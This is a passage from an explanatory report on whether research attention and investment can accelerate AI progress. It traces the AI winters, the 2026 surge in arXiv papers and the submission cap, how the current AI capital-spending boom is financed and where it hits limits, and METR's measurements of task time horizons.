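The study doesn't give a value for λ, because it doesn't separate the number of researchers from what each one achieved. If inventors learned from their neighbours, a larger community could have made each of them more productive, which would offset some of the duplication that lowers λ. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when a field doubles its research within a year than when it expands gradually. A value estimated from a sudden surge could therefore be too low for a gradual expansion, and one estimated from a gradual expansion could be too high for a surge.

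Comparing places can also overstate the national gain. If an electronics firm moved from one county to another, its new county gained patents that its old county lost. Gross and Sampat therefore compare countries as well, and find that after the war, US patenting grew much faster than foreign patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded. Relocation within the United States can't explain that whole effect. But invention also shifted towards electronics and communications, and some of the people who entered those fields might otherwise have worked on something else.

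## Research attention in AI, from the funding winters to the crowding of 2026

The attention loop has run in both directions in AI research. Early successes drew in students and sponsors, and broken promises later drove many sponsors out. Researchers call the resulting slumps AI winters. The usual history includes two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and a longer one that began around 1987.

### Broken promises in the 1970s

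Early AI depended on very few sponsors. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how ARPA, the military research agency later renamed DARPA, provided most US support for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s. Student numbers at the AI centres grew rapidly during the agency's first decade of funding.

The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that colleagues who had promised ARPA too much felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. In one project, the agency thought it was paying for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. The system it got understood English only if the speaker used the words in a particular order, and in 1974 the agency cancelled the contract, which was worth $3 million a year. In Britain, the government ended support for AI at most universities after a scathing 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

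Researchers on the whole stayed in AI when sponsors left. The historian Thomas Haigh argues this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, citing the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 23% a year during the supposed winter, compared with 19% before it. The cuts hurt a few famous labs, and members of those labs later wrote most of the memoirs.

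Joining a society costs little, so SIGART's growth is better evidence of interest than of research. It also doesn't show that AI's own success attracted the new members. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier. That growth, about 20% a year, is close to SIGART's average from 1969 to 1978. AI may have grown largely because computing did, although SIGART also grew much faster than its parent society.

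### The boom and collapse of expert systems

The loop was clearer in the 1980s. Expert systems seemed to save money. The computer maker DEC said that two of them, including one that turned customers' orders into working configurations, saved it over $40 million a year. Startups multiplied, and several leading academics founded companies. Governments then invested too, partly out of rivalry. After Japan announced an ambitious computing project, the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum campaigned to portray it as a threat to American industry. Britain and Europe started their own programmes, and DARPA began one in 1983 that eventually cost $1 billion. Employers paid well for people with only a few months' experience of AI.

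At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military's self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, the startups went under and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Much of this soon happened. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of that year. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. The boom had made such maintenance more expensive by raising specialists' wages, much as military spending raised engineers' pay in Goolsbee's data.

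Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Haigh has seen no evidence that established academics left AI in large numbers. The field shrank mainly because grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs.

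The model of the loop used so far can't produce such a fall, because it assumes that research effort rises with capability at a fixed rate, ε. Under that assumption, effort drops only when AI gets worse, and the programs of 1990 were no worse than those of 1985. Sponsors were reacting to how far researchers had fallen short of their promises. Effort can therefore grow faster than capability during a boom and then shrink while capability is still rising.

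### What the smaller field produced

Some of the most important work in AI dates from the slump. Judea Pearl published his method for reasoning with probabilities in 1988, and it changed mainstream AI research within a few years. IBM replaced hand-written grammar rules with statistics from large collections of text. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, were reading cheques commercially by 1996.

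The expert systems boom had directed people away from neural networks. A major 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and most students learned to write rules instead. This supports Solomonoff's complaint that expert systems drew talented students away from more important questions. It also suggests that a large field can advance slowly if success in one area attracts most newcomers.

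The comparison isn't a fair test of size, though. The methods that succeeded in the 1990s needed cheap computing power and large amounts of data, which earlier researchers didn't have. IBM's 1984 speech system transcribed words reliably, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Chip makers solved that problem, and their progress didn't depend on AI's popularity. Attendance at AI conferences also understates how many people were involved, because many who worked on neural networks avoided the name "AI" and met elsewhere.

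### From three researchers to 40,000 papers a month

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition competition. It easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years. By 2024, researchers had cited their paper more than 150,000 times. Companies adopted the methods quickly, and investment eventually exceeded that of the 1980s boom. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI familiar to people outside research.

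The number of papers later grew much faster. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other subjects post new papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's monthly totals.

| Month | Papers submitted | Growth per year since the previous row | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
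| September 2016 | 9,869 | | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% | 7.5 years |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% | 2.1 years |

Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026 (Avasthi, 2026), doubling about every nine months.

The growth in papers doesn't show that the attention loop sped up dramatically, because paper counts don't reliably measure research effort. Training a researcher takes years, and the growth rate quadrupled too abruptly for newly trained people to explain it. Boboris reports that each author is submitting more papers per month, partly because AI tools make parts of research faster and easier. If the 2016–2024 trend had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more, nearly two-fifths of the month's total. Those extra papers may come more from faster writing than from a larger field.

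### The cap on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap. September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers, and arXiv relies on volunteers to moderate submissions.

Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who divide one study into several articles. Splitting a study into three papers triples the paper count without adding knowledge. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay everyone else's by days or weeks. Weak papers can therefore slow down good research as well as adding little to it.

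Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on moderators' time instead of on how much science people do. She argues that AI tools and automated labs now let a researcher get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Some of the extra papers presumably report extra research. Estimating how many would require checking a sample for new results, because productive and careless authors both add to the totals.

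The cap didn't reduce the total in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September. (October is a day longer, so the rise per day was only about 1%.) The blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations could take turns submitting. Another possible explanation is that most of the growth came from people who submit only one or two papers a month, whom the cap doesn't affect.

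### More ideas than anyone can test

Good ideas add nothing to progress until someone tests them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists use AI. They used data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The surveyed researchers said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research.

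If the scientists had been working 40 hours a week, they could now do the same work in 33, which amounts to about 21% more research labour. But AI helps most with computation and analysis, so the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and to checking results. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists also reported that they spent a lot of time verifying what AI produced and were moving towards safer questions.

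A laboratory that thinks of 12 hypotheses a year and can test 10 adds 2 to its backlog each year. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 24 but testing capacity stays the same, the laboratory still tests only 10 a year, and its backlog grows by 14. It may learn more if it can now pick better hypotheses to test. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

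The scientists estimated the hours saved themselves, and many of the people who ran the study work for Google, which sells the tools. That commercial interest is less likely to explain the reports of a growing backlog. However, the survey covers science in general, and AI research needs fewer laboratories because its experiments mostly run on computers. Testing can therefore expand as quickly as a company can buy chips, and more people with ideas would be of limited use without more money for computing power.

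### Years of training and duplicated work

The attention loop is slow because each round involves training new researchers. A student inspired by ChatGPT to start a five-year doctorate in autumn 2023 will finish in 2028. Suppose each round takes five years, from a success that attracts students to the results they produce that attract the next group. If every round doubled the field's output, output would grow by about 15% a year. For output to double every year, each round would have to multiply it by 32. As long as the rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, Ord's argument about generation times rules out singular growth from this loop alone.

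Physicists and programmers can switch to AI within months, and a company can move its existing engineers to a new project in days. These moves increase effort quickly, but the supply of people with suitable skills is limited. Once they have moved, further growth depends on training new people.

Newcomers add less when they duplicate other people's work, and a surge of attention may increase duplication by drawing everyone to the same success, which in the 1980s was the expert system. The scientists' move towards safer questions could have a similar effect now, since many people have often already thought of those questions. Competing companies that keep their methods secret will also repeat one another's experiments, however able their staff are.

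### Why attention can matter more than headcount

Counting researchers doesn't capture how much more some small teams achieve than others. In 2009, Hinton and two graduate students took only months to match a speech recogniser that a large company had spent over ten years developing. The three people behind AlexNet later changed the direction of a whole field.

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and 100 of them produce half of its advances. Adding another 100 equally productive people would increase research effort by 50% but headcount by only 1%. Adding 100 typical members would increase effort by about 0.5%. So attention could speed up AI considerably if it drew a few exceptional mathematicians or engineers from other fields, and this would hardly show in headcount statistics. The historical examples are a biased sample, though, because the many small groups that failed are mostly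 forgotten.

Attention can also start rival projects. Before Japan's programme had produced much, it changed what other governments were willing to fund, though it never met its original goals. Feigenbaum's argument needed only the fear that it might succeed. The attention loop can therefore start a funding loop much faster than it can train researchers. But effort based on expectations can disappear just as quickly if results don't arrive, as it did in the collapse that followed.

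The extra effort may also go into the wrong approach. Cyc, one of the largest AI projects of the 1980s, aimed to write down everyday knowledge as rules, which its leader expected to take about 2,000 person-years. It has collected 30 million rules but never achieved his original vision, partly because building a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible.

### Has interest kept pace with capability?

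Interest in AI has not risen in proportion to capability over the long run. It grew faster than capability in the 1980s, then fell for more than a decade while the technology improved. It has risen again since 2012, at a rate that depends on how interest is measured.

Suppose AI capability doubles every year. The number of papers in arXiv's AI category has grown faster than that since 2024, which would make the response, ε, about 1.3. For arXiv as a whole, ε would be about 0.5. Both figures overstate the growth in research effort if AI tools have made papers easier to write. If the number of capable researchers grows by 23% a year, as SIGART did in the mid-1970s, ε is about 0.3. Even that may be too high, because some people would have entered the field anyway as computing grew.

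The lowest of these figures is probably the most accurate for trained researchers, because training takes so long. With an ε of 0.3, progress would accelerate only if returns to research effort, r, were above about 3.3. Computer chips had an r of about 5, but the economy as a whole and most crops fell far short of 3.3. Unless AI research has returns like those of chips, the attention loop can't produce lasting acceleration by adding people. It would need to attract unusually able researchers, or money for computers to test their ideas.

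## The AI investment boom and how long spending can grow

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the supply of trained researchers, and most of the money goes on computers. In the current version of the funding loop, revenue pays for more computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the "compute feedback loop".

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
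| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of year | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | about $150 billion (November) |
| Capital spending by five large technology companies | about $150 billion | about $260 billion | nearly $500 billion | about $770 billion |
| That spending as a share of US GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Capital spending is spending on buildings and equipment. The five companies are Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives the 2025 total and a growth rate of about 70% a year since early 2023. The other entries in that row follow the same trend.

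The GDP shares are only a rough guide to AI's cost, because some of the money goes on warehouses or on data centres abroad, and the row leaves out every other company. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that all AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, which clawdbytes (2026) puts at about 3% of US GDP and 1% of the world's. Chan and colleagues say AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

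### From better models to revenue

OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 raised its revenue to an annualised $1 billion in 2023. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic then tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, from $30 billion to about $55 billion. Revenue therefore grew faster than exponentially for more than two years.

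Revenue growth has since slowed. Revenue took about four months to double again, reaching $105 billion in August. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion in November. Growth from $105 billion to a combined $150 billion in about three months implies a doubling time of six months, close to the pace of 2025. The dates and amounts are uncertain enough that these short-run rates could be substantially wrong.

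You and Bye suggest that the surge in early 2026 came from coding agents, AI systems that do programming work, which had become good enough that many more customers would pay for them. ChatGPT had caused a similar burst, in which revenue grew more than tenfold before growth slowed to a tripling. On this reading, each burst is a temporary step up in growth, and growth would keep accelerating only if similarly important products arrived ever more often.

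Revenue is a poor measure of AI capability because it can also grow as more companies learn to use existing systems. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

AI companies also can't spend all their revenue on research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the full price those customers pay as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. OpenAI must also pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder. Both companies must pay for the computers that answer customers' requests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash from $16.3 billion in revenue, the first time its operating cash flow had been positive.

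### From revenue to capital spending

Anthropic has raised far more cash from investors than its operations have generated. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that the company raised $65 billion in a private funding round in spring 2026. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares that record with the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which also owns an AI lab. Together, Anthropic's two sales brought in 37 times the cash that its operations generated in the first half of the year.

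Anthropic's IPO price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That was about 18 times its annualised revenue, so investors were paying mainly for future growth. The company warned in its filing that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Larger companies do most of the building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Google spent $51.4 billion of that, nearly as much as the $52.5 billion its parent company, Alphabet, spent in all of 2024, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

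Analysts have underestimated the growth of AI capital spending. In January, they expected about $485 billion of spending in 2026, but by July they expected about $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026). According to Longterm Wiki, they had forecast growth of about 20% for both 2025 and 2026, but spending grew by more than 50% each time.

Until recently, the large companies could fund this spending from their existing businesses. But their capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by only 23%, and Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta spent more than their operations brought in that quarter, according to Fitzgerald's figures. Companies have started to raise money from investors. The Decoder reports that Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares, and that Amazon and the chip designer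 Nvidia sold bonds. All five large companies remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a building or a computer over its working life.

### From spending to computing power

A data centre that can draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs around $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the cost at up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

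The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI finds that growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with some signs of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant. So although spending has kept setting records, new computing power has grown exponentially at best since 2024.

If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and new computing power 2.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. This figure is approximate because companies also spend on land, buildings and cooling equipment. Without shortages, a dollar might buy more. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. Three companies supply most of that memory, and New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*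 (2026) reports that shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices. Some of the boom's spending therefore goes to higher memory prices, just as some military research money went to higher wages in Goolsbee's study.

The leading labs have grown faster than the industry. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's grew threefold a year. They could grow this fast because most of the world's AI computing power still belonged to other users. But Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, after which they could grow only about as fast as total production.

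Suppose the top labs use 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their use grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Their share would be 32% after one year, 51% after two and 82% after three, and during the fourth year they would need more computing power than exists.

### What ten times the computing power buys

The case for spending so much rests on scaling laws, regular patterns in how models improve as developers use more computing power to train them. A language model learns by predicting text. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, but the avoidable error falls by a roughly constant percentage each time training compute rises tenfold. If that percentage is 10%, a hundredfold rise leaves 81% of the avoidable error and a thousandfold rise leaves 73%. Each step removes slightly less error than the one before and takes ten times as much computing.

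Exponential growth in training compute therefore produces steady rather than accelerating progress on this measure. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold every 18 months. Better algorithms had also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold each year. Together, these gains are equivalent to a 13.5-fold rise in compute each year. Growth in training compute accounts for a little under three-fifths of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

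Small reductions in error can bring large changes in what a model can do. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was barely coherent. About four years later, GPT-4 could answer questions fluently, after training equivalent to using 100,000 to a million times as much compute as GPT-2's. Measures of useful work, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete, may therefore improve much faster than prediction error.

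### Which money would survive disappointing progress

The boom draws on several kinds of money, which would react differently if AI stopped improving as fast as investors hope.

If AI progress stopped, customers would probably keep paying for tools that already save them work. You and Bye estimate that if growth stayed brisk until August 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Profits could suffer, however, because free models might soon catch up with the leading ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best models anyone can download were about four months behind. If they caught up, the leading labs would find it harder to charge enough to pay for more research.

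Investors paid for much of the AI expansion before the revenue arrived, because they expected it to come. Anthropic, for example, announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. This funding could stop within weeks, since a company that sells new shares to cover its costs needs investors to stay optimistic. The collapse of expert systems in the 1980s showed how quickly investors can withdraw this kind of support.

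Suppliers also help their customers to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips:

- Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal.
- That company buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
- Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.
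- If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which ships the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

Most of the debt that Broadcom supports carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without its support carries 8.5%. Google makes similar promises about the rent on five data centres for Anthropic, and the builders of those centres have borrowed another $15.2 billion.

These promises make loans cheaper but concentrate the risk. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as Broadcom's sales were falling and second-hand chips were losing value. Supplier support also makes it harder to tell how much lenders trust an AI company, since lenders provided only 13% of the money for the chips without that support.

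Governments have reasons to spend that don't depend on profits. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides $52 billion in subsidies and a 25% tax credit, according to EnkiAI's *AI Compute Financing, $35 B Apollo Deal for Anthropic*. Rivalry with China helped the act pass Congress, much as fear of Japan's computing project had led to larger budgets in the 1980s. Rivalry can continue even if AI disappoints commercially, but the subsidies equal only about 7% of what four companies expect to spend in 2026, and companies receive the tax credit only if they keep building.

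Contracts would delay any fall in spending. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that an earlier draft of the company's prospectus listed $518 billion of computing that it largely could not cancel. The payments due by 2030 average about $108 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, so the company can meet them only if it keeps growing or keeps raising money.

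Even if spending stopped suddenly, research effort would not fall immediately, because the data centres would remain. Google expects its servers to last six years. Effort would stop growing, then shrink as old machines wore out. Others could also take over a bankrupt lab's computers at a lower price.

### A rough estimate of the funding response

The funding response, ε, is estimated as the logarithm of yearly growth in effort divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in technology. The table below is only an illustration. Its third column uses the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. The last column adds another threefold gain from improvements made after a model's main training, an informal estimate by Anthropic that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites.

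| Measure of effort | Growth per year | ε if technology improves 3-fold a year | ε if it improves 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by large companies | 1.7-fold | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Growth accelerates if ε is greater than 1/r, where r is the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which imply a threshold between 0.53 and 0.83. Estimates of ε depend on the measure used, so the funding loop may be strong enough to accelerate progress or less than half as strong as it needs to be.

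These estimates are probably too high because they count the whole rise in effort as a response to better AI. The measures also don't separate research from serving customers. Calculating r from the same growth rates would be uninformative, because any steady trend would then appear to lie on the threshold, as with computer chips.

A correlation between spending and progress doesn't show that one causes the other. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will rise together. Cheaper chips could have caused both trends by improving models and making larger projects affordable. Investors also spend because they expect progress, so even if spending rose before a breakthrough, it may not have caused it.

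The evidence is stronger for some links in the loop than for others. Researchers can train similar models with different amounts of computing power and compare the results, so scaling laws are good evidence that more computing power reduces errors. Revenue surged after coding agents improved, which is reasonable evidence that more capable models attract money. The evidence is weaker that a larger budget produces a proportionally better lab. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power in 2025, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue the next year.

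### Why the share of the economy must stop rising

Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually exceed everything the economy produces. Suppose AI capital spending equals 3% of US GDP in 2026 and keeps growing by 70% a year, while GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. AI's share would reach 8% in 2028 and 21% in 2030, and pass 100% in 2034. AI spending would exceed world GDP two years later.

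Spending would have to rise even faster to keep the labs' computing power growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates that it would need to more than double every year from $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $32 trillion in 2032, about the size of the US economy today. Revenue growth has a similar limit. You and Bye point out that if revenue tripled every year, by simple extrapolation it would match the current world economy in about six years.

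Once AI spending stops rising as a share of GDP, it can grow only as fast as GDP. If each dollar still bought 1.5 times as much computing power every year, new capacity would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Its doubling time would lengthen from 9 months to about 19. With r equal to 1, progress in AI technology would gradually slow to the same pace, even though companies were spending more on it than ever. The rising share produces several years of unusually fast progress and then a slowdown, unless AI starts to speed up research by other means.

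Some forecasts imply slower growth in spending. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. At that pace, new computing power would double in a year. Goldman Sachs forecasts that the same companies will spend $5.3 trillion by 2030, starting from up to $725 billion in 2026, according to investingLive (2026). If the total covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it implies average growth of only about 19% a year.

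OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026 and, according to SaaStr, has projected $121 billion for 2028. That is growth of 56% a year, compared with the threefold growth of recent years. The projection may be out of date, and forecasters have underestimated AI spending before. But for the fourfold growth to continue, they would have to underestimate spending by a much larger margin every year.

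### Chips, power, construction and credit

Physical shortages could slow growth long before AI takes up a large share of the economy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* explains that shortages of fast memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Factories could have produced more of the processors themselves. New factories relieve such shortages, but they take years to build.

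The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Developers need sites with permits and a large grid connection, so they can't build on just any empty field. Anthropic's programme used five sites from several developers, partly so that work could proceed at all of them at once.

Construction also takes time. Meta won't start paying rent on two large projects in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, which temporarily limited how much it could spend.

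Long delays make expansion riskier. If demand triples every year and a data centre takes one year to build, its owner must judge whether demand will be three times as high when it opens. If construction takes three years, the owner must judge whether demand will be 27 times as high. Epoch AI (2025) raised the possibility that such delays would slow the growth of computing power. Delays also determine how long each round of the funding loop takes. If two years pass between a successful model and the data centres that its success pays for, only two full rounds can be completed by the end of 2030.

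People disagree about whether credit is a constraint. The Information describes capital, not computing power, as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI concludes in its study of Anthropic that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that its owner could not have paid for itself. This is good evidence about loans of that size, but weaker evidence about borrowing on the scale that continued growth would need. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Their first deal limits Broadcom's losses to $29 billion for a little over one gigawatt. If Broadcom backed all the planned capacity on the same terms, it could be liable for more than $500 billion. Its liability would fall as labs made their payments, but lenders might doubt a promise that large well before then.

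### If AI makes the economy grow faster

The share argument assumes that GDP keeps growing at about its usual rate, but AI could do enough useful work to speed that growth up. Spending on AI could then also grow faster without taking a larger share of GDP. You and Bye accept that revenue growth might continue for this reason, and conclude that it must either slow within about six years or accompany a dramatic change in the economy.

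A modest boost to economic growth would not be enough to keep AI spending on its present path. If AI raised US growth from 5% to 10% a year, AI spending as a share of the economy would pass 100% in 2035 instead of 2034. For that share to stay constant while spending grew by 70% a year, the economy would also have to grow by 70% a year. Faster growth could therefore sustain the spending only if AI caused something like an explosion in economic output, which would have to include houses, food and machines as well as software.

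Revenue is also a poor guide to how much AI enlarges the economy. If a company replaces $1 million of paid work with $1 million of AI and produces the same amount, AI revenue rises, but the economy grows only if the workers it replaced produce something elsewhere. On the other hand, a medical discovery made with $1,000 of AI could be worth billions. The funding loop can keep accelerating only if AI adds a lot of output and enough of it is reinvested in chips and research.

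## Has measured AI progress sped up?

Record spending on AI can cause an intelligence explosion only if it makes AI improve faster and faster. The most widely cited evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how many hours they take skilled humans. As with chess ratings, this choice of scale affects the shape of the curve of progress over time.

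### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a program that classifies data. METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

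Each AI attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the AI's success rate from the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. Suppose an AI's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long:

| Time a skilled person needs | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
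|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and 80% of the time on tasks that take 15 minutes. This fourfold gap is realistic. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), after its horizons double twice, AI can do 80% of the time what it can do half the time today.

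A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about an hour, though the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

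### Shorter doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it again in November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

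| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The second and third rows cover the same years, so they differ because they use different tasks, not because progress sped up.

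Estimates of individual models' horizons are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12 hours. These estimates imply a doubling about every two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon might have been barely longer than Opus 4.5's or 13 times as long. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the estimate was.

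The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only 5 of its 31 long tasks had measured human times, and in May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. It found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short,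 and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

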